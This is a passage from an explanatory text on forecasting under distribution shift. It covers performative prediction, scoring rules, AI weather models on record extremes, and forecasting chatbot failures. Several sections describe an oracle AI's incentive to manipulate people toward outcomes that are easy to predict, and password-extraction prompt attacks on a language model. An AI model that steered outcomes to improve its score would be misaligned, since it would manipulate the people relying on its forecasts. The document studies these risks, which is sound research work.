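A model can have a low performative risk because it predicts well or because it changes what happens. To separate the two, let $\phi$ be the old model and $\theta$ the new one, and write $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D)$ for the average loss of $\theta$ on data from $D$. Adding and subtracting the new model's risk on the old data gives

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

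The learning term measures how well the new model predicts the world as it was under the old one. The steering term is the change in risk from changing the world, and is negative when that change lowers the risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner apply the distinction to digital platforms. A video service can lower its error by finding out what people like to watch, or by pushing them toward videos they will predictably click on.

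Suppose the hospital replaces its cold-day forecast of 75% with 83.3%. On days that follow the old forecast, shortages have a probability of 75%, and the new forecast would score 0.1944, worse than the old forecast's 0.1875. Steering then lowers the new forecast's score by 0.0111, to 0.1833. The whole improvement comes from steering. On days that follow either forecast, the new forecast is further from the actual probability of a shortage than the old forecast was on its own days.

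An analyst can estimate the learning term by testing the new model on data from before its introduction, and the total from data collected afterward. The difference is the steering term only if nothing else changed between the two periods. If a mild winter makes shortages easier to predict, an analyst who simply compares the two periods will mistake the effect of the weather for steering.

### Rewarding forecasters for accuracy

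Proper scoring rules are meant to reward forecasters for reporting what they believe, but this depends on the forecast not affecting the outcome. In an extreme case, an event happens with whatever probability $p$ the forecaster announces, so every forecast is perfectly calibrated. The expected Brier score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, 0.09 for 10%, and zero for 0% or 100%. A forecaster rewarded for a low score therefore gains by making the event either impossible or certain.

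Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace the problem to the usual split of the expected squared error into the forecaster's error and unavoidable noise. For an announced probability $p$ and a true probability $q$,

$$E[(p-y)^2] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

If $q$ depends on $p$, it can pay to accept some error in exchange for less noise.

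How much error depends on the strength of the influence. Suppose $q$ rises by $\alpha$ for each unit of $p$. Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero shows that the best-scoring forecast, unless it is 0% or 100%, satisfies

$$p - q = \alpha\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

On cold days, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the best forecast is 33.3 points above 50%, so it is 6.7 points too high.

Changing the score does not solve this in general. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public, which again makes it a fixed point. They prove that for every strictly proper score, there are situations with a single honest forecast in which another forecast scores better. They also show that if the response to the forecast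 is drawn at random from a smooth and varied enough family, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being honest, leaving aside forecasts that rule out some outcome.

A simulation of 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes gave a sense of how large the errors might be. The forecast with the best Brier score was on average 0.10 from the true distribution in Euclidean distance, about the same as moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. Because the responses were invented, the simulation can't show how strongly real forecasts influence events.

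With only two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some scores can keep the error as small as desired, but they are impractical. For a slope of up to 1 and an error of at most 0.7 percentage points, the score used in the proof penalizes a small misstatement about 130,000 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. Any score with such a guarantee provably has similarly uneven penalties. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

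A further problem arises when several forecasts would come true. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability is

$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

| Announced probability | Resulting probability | Error in points | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
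| 3% | 8.2% | 5.2 | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 5.4 | 0.054 |

Three forecasts are honest, meaning that each matches the probability of a run once it is published. Two of them, 10% and 90%, get equally good Brier scores, although the bank would probably survive after the first and collapse after the second. A forecast of 100% scores best because publishing it makes a run almost certain.

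Oesterheld and colleagues wrote about this partly because AI safety researchers have proposed *oracle AI*, a system that makes predictions but does not pursue goals of its own, as a safer way to use very capable AI. A proper score looks like a natural training objective for such a system. The theorems show that a system that maximizes such a score, and can work out how people will respond, has an incentive to manipulate them. It would score best by bringing about whichever outcomes are easiest to predict, whether or not anyone wants them.

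The result describes the best-scoring forecast, which a given training method may not find. Language models learn to predict text using the logarithmic score, which is also proper, but their predictions cannot change text that already exists. The incentive appears when developers reward a system for predicting events that happen after people read its predictions.

A training method doesn't reward the system for influencing outcomes if each update fits the predictions to the latest outcomes and treats their distribution as fixed, as ordinary retraining does. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under suitable conditions such methods lead to honest forecasts. In the bank example, retraining from any starting forecast below 60% ends at 10%, and retraining from any above 60% ends at 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, but what happens to the bank depends on an arbitrary starting forecast.

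### Forecasting each option separately

One way to avoid the circularity is to forecast what would happen under each possible response. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified epidemic as an example. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large wave is above 50%, and the wave comes unless they do. No single forecast can be right. But a forecaster can correctly announce that there will be a wave without distancing and none with it, whatever the officials do. This works if the forecast affects the wave only through the officials' decision. If people who read the forecast also choose to stay at home, it can still change the outcome under each policy.

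A forecaster may gain by misreporting an option that nobody will then choose. Suppose treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 25%, and a hospital uses whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster reports these figures, the hospital chooses A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who reports 20% for A and 25% for B gets the hospital to choose B, and the expected score is 0.1875. Nobody discovers the false forecast for A because the hospital never uses A, and the forecast for B is correct. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores cannot in general prevent misreporting when forecasts influence the choice, even if each option has its own forecast.

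Researchers have proposed several remedies, each with its own requirements:

- The hospital can pay the forecaster according to how many patients recover. The forecaster then wants it to choose A, but could still exaggerate A's success rate. Adding a small proper score corrects this, as long as the hospital knows a lower limit on the difference between the treatments.
- It can score only the error and leave out the noise. With $n$ patients, a recovery rate of $\hat{p}$ and a forecast of $f$, an unbiased estimate of the squared error is $(\hat{p}-f)^2 - \hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/(n-1)$. This takes at least two patients per treatment in use. The forecaster no longer gains by steering the hospital toward B, but doesn't lose by it either.
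- It can choose treatments partly at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. Some patients then get the treatment that looks worse.
- It can have forecasters compete, so that one's gain is another's loss. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proves that this removes their incentive to influence the choice. In toy experiments, training on this objective improved accuracy and could eliminate manipulation that a model had already learned.

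For forecasts of a single yes-or-no event, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) identifies a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation in a model with audits.

### Calibration is always possible

The theorem of 1954 needs a continuous response and doesn't provide a practical way to find the forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removes both limitations by allowing the forecaster to randomize. The results cover cases in which forecasts affect outcomes but not inputs, and the response may have any number of jumps. The forecasts have to pass a set $C$ of tests:

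$$\big|E[c(x,p)\,(y-p)]\big| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

With $c = 1$, the average forecast has to match the average outcome, and other tests require this for particular inputs or forecasts.

The method uses an algorithm that keeps such errors low on any sequence, such as defensive forecasting. Because its guarantee holds against an adversary, it also holds when the outcomes are people's responses to the forecasts. The forecaster runs the algorithm for $n$ rounds, publishing each forecast and recording what follows. From then on, the forecaster picks one of the $n$ forecasting rules at random each time and announces its forecast. With $|C|$ tests that vary continuously with the forecast, and a probability $\delta$ of failure, the remaining error is at most

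$$\sqrt{\frac{|C|}{n}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\log|C| + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

For 20 tests and $\delta = 5\%$, this is about 0.14 after 10,000 rounds and 0.014 after a million. The error shrinks at the same rate as when forecasts have no influence. This answers Morgenstern's objection in principle, provided people keep responding in the same way.

But the forecasts can be calibrated and still be useless. In Perdomo's example, the event is always one percentage point more likely than announced for forecasts up to 50%, and one point less likely for higher ones, so no forecast matches the event's actual probability. If a forecaster announces 50% half of the time and 50.1% the rest of the time, the event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49.1% after the second. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.05%, and only a test that can tell 50% from 50.1% would detect a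 problem. Yet the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their Brier score is about 0.25. No constant forecast scores worse, and announcing 0% every time would score 0.01.

Perdomo concludes that good predictions in such settings have to steer outcomes as well as match them. But a forecaster who announces 0% doesn't know any more about the event. Every constant forecast in this example is off by one percentage point, so the error part of the Brier score is always 0.0001. Announcing 0% improves the score only by making the event rare, and announcing 100% improves it just as much by making the event almost certain.

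If the event is a bed shortage, patients would much prefer the forecast of 0%, but both forecasts get the same Brier score. Kim and Perdomo (2022) point out in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* that a loss can also encode which outcomes people want. A hospital that minimizes such a loss is both predicting what will happen to its patients and choosing what should happen to them.

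## Experiments that withhold or alter the training conditions

The theorems describe what can go wrong under stated assumptions, but they don't predict how well a particular model will perform after a particular shift. Controlled experiments can measure this, because the researchers create the shift themselves and compare forecasts made under shifted and normal conditions. Removing training data leaves a model less to learn from, so a careful experiment includes a control model trained on an equally small dataset that still contains the cases of interest.

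### Removing the strongest cyclones

Weather suits this design because the same physical laws govern weak and strong storms. A storm stronger than any in the training data is therefore a covariate shift, and the experiment tests whether a model can predict its behavior from weaker storms.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead and uses each forecast as input for the next. They trained it on data from 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. They measured a cyclone's strength by its central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, pressures below 988 hectopascals (hPa) correspond roughly to Categories 3 to 5, and those below 970 hPa to Category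 5.

| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though too weak on average |
| Random | 25% of the data, but no strong cyclones | About as good as with the full set |
| No strong cyclones | All data with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also 25% | Barely below 980 hPa |
| None in one basin (two versions) | The same, but only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic | Well below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |

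Sun and colleagues trained five models on each set, starting from different random weights, so the results wouldn't depend on luck. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, using 51 slightly different starting states for each storm. Some forecasts began a day before the storm passed 988 hPa and others a day after.

Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical example. In almost all of the 255 forecasts from the full version, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. In all 255 forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days, at least 10 hPa too high at the storm's peak. Forecasters often judge uncertainty by how much the forecasts in such a set, called an *ensemble*, differ. Here every forecast in the ensemble missed a Category 5 storm, so their agreement would have falsely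 reassured forecasters.

When forecasts began after a storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, the version trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storm would weaken toward the pressures in its training data. None of this version's forecasts reached the lowest observed pressures. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulated atmosphere had become unstable.

This did not show up in the usual scores. The full, random and no-strong-cyclone versions had similar average errors for global and tropical weather, and they forecast Category 1 and 2 storms about equally well. Intense cyclones cover a small part of the globe for a few days, so even a large error in one hardly changes a global average.

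The version without strong cyclones had trained on many pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. Those storms didn't help, probably because they get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapor releases when it condenses. Training on strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help. A version trained on those, but on no strong cyclones in the Western Pacific, did about as well as the full version for 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms. A forecaster therefore could not have identified the storms the model could handle by checking that each input lay within its past range.

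Adding physical constraints to the model might not fix the problem. In a real cyclone, the pressure gradient roughly balances the other forces on the circling wind, and FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the center. But the version trained on the full dataset broke it just as badly and still forecast strong storms much better.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but did not test any. *Beyond the record* (2026) disputes the broader claim that AI models usually fail to forecast weather beyond historical extremes. The experiment also withheld a wide range of storm intensities, and a model trained on many Category 4 storms might forecast its first Category 5 storm better.

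### Extrapolation and translocation

In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km wide. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, nevertheless forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, distinguish two ways in which a model could do this:

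- *Extrapolation* is learning from weaker events in the same place.
- *Translocation* is learning from events elsewhere that were at least as strong and had similar dynamics.

A study of GraphCast's forecast of heavy rain in Dubai concludes that the model succeeded by translocation, meaning that it applied what it had learned from storms in other regions. Between 20 and 50 degrees north, the training data contained many storms of the same type with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The researchers also calculated how much small changes in the weather at each location would alter GraphCast's six-hour forecast for Dubai. Conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific had an effect, although even the fastest winds travel only about 2,150 km in six hours. The model therefore uses information from far away, but this doesn't prove that it learned about heavy rain from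 distant storms.

Unlike the cyclone experiment, this study is observational, because nobody changed GraphCast's training data. A direct test would retrain the model without the similar storms from other regions and check whether it missed the Dubai rain. Sun and colleagues considered this too expensive, so they inferred the cause from one successful forecast, the storms in the archive and the earlier results with FourCastNet. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that a later version of the study found similar success with AIFS, another AI model. That makes it less likely that GraphCast succeeded by chance, but it doesn't establish how either model predicted the rain.

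The evidence against extrapolation is also indirect. Sun and colleagues looked at five storms from 2020 to 2023 that each brought at least 90 mm of rain in 12 hours, which is rare but within the training range. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. A model that underestimates extremes within its training range seems unlikely to predict larger ones correctly. However, these models smooth out sharp features, because training penalizes a slightly misplaced burst of rain twice, once where it fell and once where the model put it. This smoothing could hide some ability to extrapolate. For example, the AI model FuXi's forecast stayed below the old Dubai record five days ahead but reached 44 mm one day ahead, when the model smooths less.

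This distinction affects which cases count as out-of-distribution. A 38°C day may be new at one hospital but common in the training data of a model that covers hospitals in several climates. Whether data from the other hospitals improves forecasts for that one depends on whether people in both places respond to heat in the same way, just as storms apparently behaved similarly in the two oceans.

In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods in a Texas rainfall archive, including Hurricane Harvey, then had a generative model continue each storm from its first hours. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. But the researchers had instructed the model to produce extreme storms, and it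 tends to make storms too long and too wet. The model can therefore produce plausible storms beyond its training range, which is useful for testing flood defenses. Forecasting would also require predicting which storms will become extreme, and here the researchers gave the model that information.

Researchers can also keep the training data fixed and alter a forecast's starting conditions. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) gave a 2017 California storm the starting conditions of a future or a pre-industrial climate. A physical model served as the reference, since nobody can observe the same storm in another climate. In the future climate, two AI models lost nearly all of the effect of the change within 24 hours. Those models are now old, and Sun and colleagues cite other work that found relatively robust short-range skill under climate change.

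### Shocks in a simulated process

Researchers know the whole process behind the outcomes in a simulation, but not in real weather. Machine-learning benchmarks such as WILDS (2021) and Wild-Time (2022) used real shifts between places or years, where several things may change at once. Wang (2026) argues in *Noise Titration* that researchers cannot properly test claims about robustness on a single historical record. Wang instead generates series from known equations and adds shocks of a known type, time and size, such as a drift in the parameters or a switch to different equations.

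The benchmark also adds normally distributed noise with a known variance $\sigma^2$ to the simulated path $\mu$, so the correct forecast is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Lowering the noise step by step shows when the model's own errors become detectable. If its errors pass a statistical test at a noise level of 0.001 but fail at 0.0001, the model is accurate to about 0.001. Raising the noise shows when the model stops following the process and predicts only the average.

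Wang compared Fern, a model Wang designed, with several large models pre-trained on many kinds of time series. The table gives mean squared errors over 64 steps for Fern and Chronos-2, which was usually the best of the pre-trained models on the chaotic systems. The first two systems in the table are chaotic, so small differences grow quickly.

| System | Fern, no shock | Fern, drifting parameters | Chronos-2, no shock | Chronos-2, drifting parameters |
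|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 1.34 | 4.48 | 54.9 | 46.9 |
| Rössler | 0.024 | 0.059 | 1.04 | 11.0 |
| Seasonal autoregression | 0.063 | 0.342 | 0.057 | 0.373 |
| Double well | 0.056 | 0.624 | 0.047 | 0.630 |

Wang suggests that the pre-trained models forecast by finding a similar stretch in the recent data and repeating what followed, which stops working when the process changes. The Rössler results fit this explanation, since the drift multiplied Chronos-2's error by about 11 and Fern's by 2.5. The Lorenz results don't fit it, because Chronos-2 did badly there even without a shock and its error was slightly lower with one, so chaos alone explains the failure. On the two non-chaotic systems, the drift raised both models' errors by similar factors, about 5 to 7 for the seasonal series and 11 to 13 for the double well.

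Wang trained Fern for the benchmark but ran the other models without any such training, so the large gap between the models on the chaotic systems is also an unfair measure of robustness. Comparing the same model with and without the shock is more informative, though still flawed, because a shock can change how widely a series swings and therefore how large a typical error is.

### Forecasting the worst failures of an AI system

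The process that researchers alter can also be the use of an AI system. Developers might test a chatbot on thousands of prompts before release, while users later send it billions, so the worst failures may never occur in testing. In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed forecasting them from near misses. For each test prompt, the developer measures the probability $p$ of a failure and converts it to a score, $s = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. If $S(s)$ is the share of prompts that score above $s$, the method fits a straight line to the highest scores:

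$$\log S(s) \approx a s + b$$

Among $n$ prompts, about one will exceed the score at which $S(s) = 1/n$. Extending the line to that point gives a forecast of $-(\log n + b)/a$ for the worst prompt's score.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested this method on a small language model whose instructions contain a password it must not reveal. Each prompt tries to extract the password, and $p$ is the probability that the first word-piece of the reply is the password. The researchers used 44 prompts to forecast the worst result among 891 others. When both sets came from the same mix of prompts, the squared error of the forecast, measured in the logarithm of the probability, was 3.08. It rose to 13.83 when the 44 came only from the mildest family of prompts and the 891 from the other families. The square roots of these errors correspond to forecasts that were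 typically wrong by factors of about 6 and about 40.

The error was already large without the deliberate shift because the game included a few very effective prompts, which were usually missing from the set of 44. The method also failed on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven language models that Schwarzer and Niekum tried, it underestimated the highest probability that any of these prompts would produce a reply beginning with an offensive word.

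Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the language model until the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 59 with the shift and 61 without it. However, training for the shift required samples of the prompts that the model would later face, and a developer who has these has already foreseen the shift. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases, if enough prompts are in use.

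The remedy is a form of steering because it lowers forecast error by changing the system being forecast. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, partly because the model became less safe. Its highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method prevents this by blocking the training signal for any prompt where it would raise the risk of a leak. With this restriction, training greatly reduced the risk of leaks as well as lowering the forecast error.

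### Forecasting the shift itself

All of these experiments test how a model performs after a shift, but a forecaster would rather know in advance that one is coming. In October 2026, Caltech's *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI* announced progress on models that predict irreversible shifts in climate and other systems. The announcement is based on *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues, 2023). A *tipping point* is an abrupt and often irreversible change in how a system behaves, such as a sudden loss of cloud cover after a slow rise in carbon dioxide.

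The method makes use of the fact that models fail after a shift:

1. Train a neural network only on data from before the tipping point.
2. Run it forward to forecast the system's future.
3. Check each forecast against a physical law that must always hold, such as conservation of mass.
4. If a forecast breaks the law by more than a set amount, predict a tipping point at that time.

The network's training data include none of the system's behavior after the tipping point, so its forecasts for that period tend to be wrong. Researchers cannot yet check these forecasts against observations, but they can detect an error in advance if a forecast violates a known law.

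To set the alarm threshold, the researchers measure the violations in $n$ forecasts from before any tipping point. With probability $1-\delta$, the observed distribution of violations differs from the true one by at most

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

at every size of violation. Allowing for this margin gives a limit on the rate of false alarms. For a limit of 5% with 95% confidence, the method needs at least 738 such forecasts. There is no matching limit on missed tipping points, because that would depend on how the network fails in conditions it has never seen.

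Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues tested the method only on simulated systems: two standard sets of chaotic equations, a simplified model of low clouds, and a two-dimensional flow of air over a wing. In the cloud model, the method forecast the tipping point 2.45 years ahead to within 0.03 years (about 11 days), and the only physical law it needed was conservation of mass. In the wing tests, networks trained on a smoother flow before the wing stalled could forecast changes in a more turbulent flow, though some networks did so better than others. Traditional warning signs, such as a rise in the correlation between a system's current and recent states, were unreliable in the systems studied.

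These successes are consistent with the theory of unannounced shifts. In each simulation, the same equations produce the behavior on both sides of the tipping point while a condition such as the wing's angle slowly changes, so earlier data contain some information about what is coming. The forecaster also knows a physical law that continues to hold. By contrast, past data on money holdings gave no sign of the 1984 British law that allowed interest on checking accounts, and no conservation law restricted how people would respond to it. The method has not yet predicted a tipping point outside a simulation, even for the climate.

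### Shifts that nobody simulated

Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, want developers to test AI climate models on extremes and on invented climate histories before anyone relies on the models. They point out that data for many future conditions don't exist yet. Researchers need examples of a kind of event before they can withhold it from training, and someone has to think of a shock and describe it before it can be simulated.

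A hospital could test its admissions model on simulations of a heat wave, a flu pandemic and the closure of a neighboring emergency department. If the model passed all three tests, the hospital would know more about how the model performs in those events. It could not conclude that the model had a high chance of forecasting well after the next distribution shift, because it did not draw the tests at random from the shifts that will occur. Adding tests helps with the events they cover, but as in the two-worlds argument, models that make the same predictions for every tested event can still make different predictions for an untested one.

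A failed test is easier to use than a passed one, since one failure is enough to show that a model needs a safeguard against that kind of shift. Success may not carry over even to a shift that looks similar. In the cyclone experiment, FourCastNet learned more about a Category 5 storm from strong storms in another ocean than from weaker ones in the same ocean, though a forecaster could reasonably have expected the opposite.

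## Retrospective tests: weather records and the choice of score

Researchers can also test forecasts on shifts that really happened. Weather archives suit this because a record for heat, cold or wind is broken somewhere in the world almost every day. In 2026, several groups tested AI models on record-breaking weather and reached conflicting conclusions. They scored the forecasts differently and used different data on the actual weather.

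### Record heat, cold and wind in 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They divided the world's land outside Antarctica into about 244,000 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017. Any value in 2020 beyond these limits counted as a record, so a mild January day could be a heat record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

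Over the whole year, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES, except Pangu-Weather for temperature. But on the records alone, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes), and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The AI models forecast fewer records than occurred and underestimated the ones that did, while HRES forecast about the right number. The results for 2018 were similar.

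The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. This agrees with the experiment in which FourCastNet, trained without strong cyclones, could not forecast them. One of the researchers said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

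### Why a perfect average underestimates records

The three AI models are *deterministic*: they forecast a single number for each place and time. Developers usually train such models to minimize squared error, so their forecasts approximate the average of the possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the record* both object that even a good forecast of the average will look bad when judged on record-breaking events.

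Suppose each outcome is the sum of a signal, which the forecaster knows in advance, and noise, which nobody can know:

$$y = s + e$$

Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The perfect average forecast is $s$. Now pick out the days with a particular outcome $y$ and ask what the forecasts were:

$$E[s \mid y] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\;y = \frac{y}{2}$$

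On days with an outcome of 3, the perfect forecasts averaged 1.5. On days with an outcome of 4, they averaged 2, so the shortfall grew from 1.5 to 2. Nothing caps these forecasts, and they are unbiased when we select days by forecast instead, since outcomes average 1.5 after a forecast of 1.5. Selecting by outcome picks days with large noise that no forecaster could have predicted.

The forecasts also predict too few records. If the old record is 3, outcomes exceed it on 1.7% of days, but the perfect average exceeds it on only 0.13%.

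Selecting by the outcome also favors exaggeration. A forecaster who adds 1.5 to every forecast has a mean squared error of 0.5 on days with an outcome of 3, compared with 2.75 for the perfect average. Over all days, however, the exaggerated forecasts have an error of 3.25 instead of 1. Statisticians call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*. If people judge forecasts only after extreme events, forecasters can score better by always predicting extremes. A hospital that reviews its forecasts only for the ten busiest days of the year will find them too low on average even if they are perfect, and might make them worse by raising them.

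The objection can explain much of the pattern in the AI models' errors, including the low number of forecast records and the growth of the errors with the margin. It doesn't explain why HRES did better on the same cases. HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, which in the example would be the signal plus fresh noise. On days with an outcome of 3, such a simulation also averages 1.5, but the fresh noise raises its mean squared error from 2.75 to 3.75. With the same information as the perfect average, it would therefore have larger errors on the records too. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information about these events, a tendency to overstate extremes, or reference data that suited it.

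Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran further checks. In one, they selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, using only those where both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted to operational data had forecast a record. HRES was still more accurate. In another, they shifted all of a model's forecasts up or down to trade missed records against false alarms. When the two models caught the same share of records, HRES had fewer false alarms than GraphCast. These results are harder to attribute to selection, although they still depend on which data define a record.

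### A score that counts false alarms

The *threshold-weighted CRPS* concentrates on extremes without selecting cases by their outcome. Whereas the ordinary CRPS covers every threshold, the weighted version covers only those above a chosen level $t$, such as the old record:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}_t(F,y) = \int_{t}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx$$

Suppose the record is 40°C and the forecast is a bell curve centered on 41°C with a standard deviation of 1°C, which gives a new record an 84% chance. The table compares this forecast with one that rules out anything above 40°C. Lower scores are better.

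| Outcome | Forecast around 41°C | Forecast with no chance of a record |
|---|---|---|
| 43°C | 1.45 | 3.00 |
| 38°C | 0.60 | 0 |

The first forecast receives a penalty of 0.60 for its false alarm on the 38°C day. A study of only observed records would leave that day out, so a forecaster who predicted record heat every day would never be penalized for false alarms. The weighted score includes every day and remains proper because the researchers fix the threshold in advance from historical data. It ignores differences between forecasts below the threshold, so it can't replace the ordinary CRPS as a measure of general quality.

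*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) applied this score to deterministic models like those Zhang and colleagues had tested. It first converted each model's single-number forecasts into probabilities, using the outcomes that had followed similar forecasts from that model at the same place. In the example with signal and noise, a forecast of 1.5 would become a bell curve around 1.5, with a 7% chance of an outcome above 3. Someone who knows how the model's past forecasts turned out can therefore see a risk of a record even when the forecast is well below it.

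With this conversion, GraphCast did better than HRES on monthly records in 2020 for every variable, type of record and lead time. Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same year they scored, so the result measures how much information the forecasts contained. A forecaster working in real time would have got somewhat less out of them. When they fitted it to 2018 and 2019 instead, for HRES and Pangu-Weather, the two models' ranking mostly stayed the same for the hottest and coldest 1% of values, but they did not report this comparison for records.

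Biegert and colleagues also describe a test on records from 2022 in which HRES and three AI models started from the same data and were scored against the same data. HRES did best when only observed records counted. Under the threshold-weighted score with converted forecasts, it was still the best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. The AI models' errors were mainly missed records, while HRES's were mainly false alarms. Part of HRES's advantage on observed records therefore came from forecasting extremes more often, but the results at short lead times suggest that it also had some skill that the AI models lacked.

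### Ensembles and the records of 2022

Weather services usually issue probabilities based on an ensemble. Researchers can build one from a deterministic AI model by running it from many slightly different starting states. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) did this with three models in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. The resulting ensembles came closer to the European centre's physics-based ensemble but matched neither it nor an AI model trained to produce probabilities.

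Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic AI models to struggle with records too, because these models learn from the same historical data. Their study did not include any such models, and in May 2026 they said they were still evaluating them. Two studies from October 2026 tested the prediction on records from 2022.

Wessel and colleagues studied forecasts of heat over land up to five days ahead. They compared the physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (an operational version of Google DeepMind's GenCast). They also included a statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, since weather services rarely publish raw output. In the table, the first column of results covers all lead times and the other two cover forecasts three days ahead.

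| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Records that occurred for each one forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

For about two in five records, none of the physics-based ensemble's 50 forecasts was as hot as the actual temperature. But this figure comes from selecting cases by their outcome, the practice that Wessel and colleagues criticize. In the example with signal and noise, all 50 members of even a perfect ensemble would fall below the outcome 19% of the time when the outcome is 3, compared with 2% of the time across all outcomes.

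The corrected ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, but partly because it forecast them too often, and its Brier score improved much less than WeatherNext 2's. The Brier score counts false alarms, so it is better evidence than the number of missed records that the AI ensembles were ahead. WeatherNext 2 also improved the threshold-weighted CRPS by 22–24% at every threshold that Wessel and colleagues tried, from the hottest tenth of values up to records.

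*Beyond the record* tests forecasts of heat, cold and wind up to ten days ahead, with records defined by the years 1979 to 2021. It compares the physics-based ensemble with four AI ensembles: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini. To test whether the AI models lose their advantage as the weather becomes more extreme, the researchers moved the threshold beyond the old record in steps. They measured these steps in standard deviations of each place's most extreme value for the calendar month, calculated across years.

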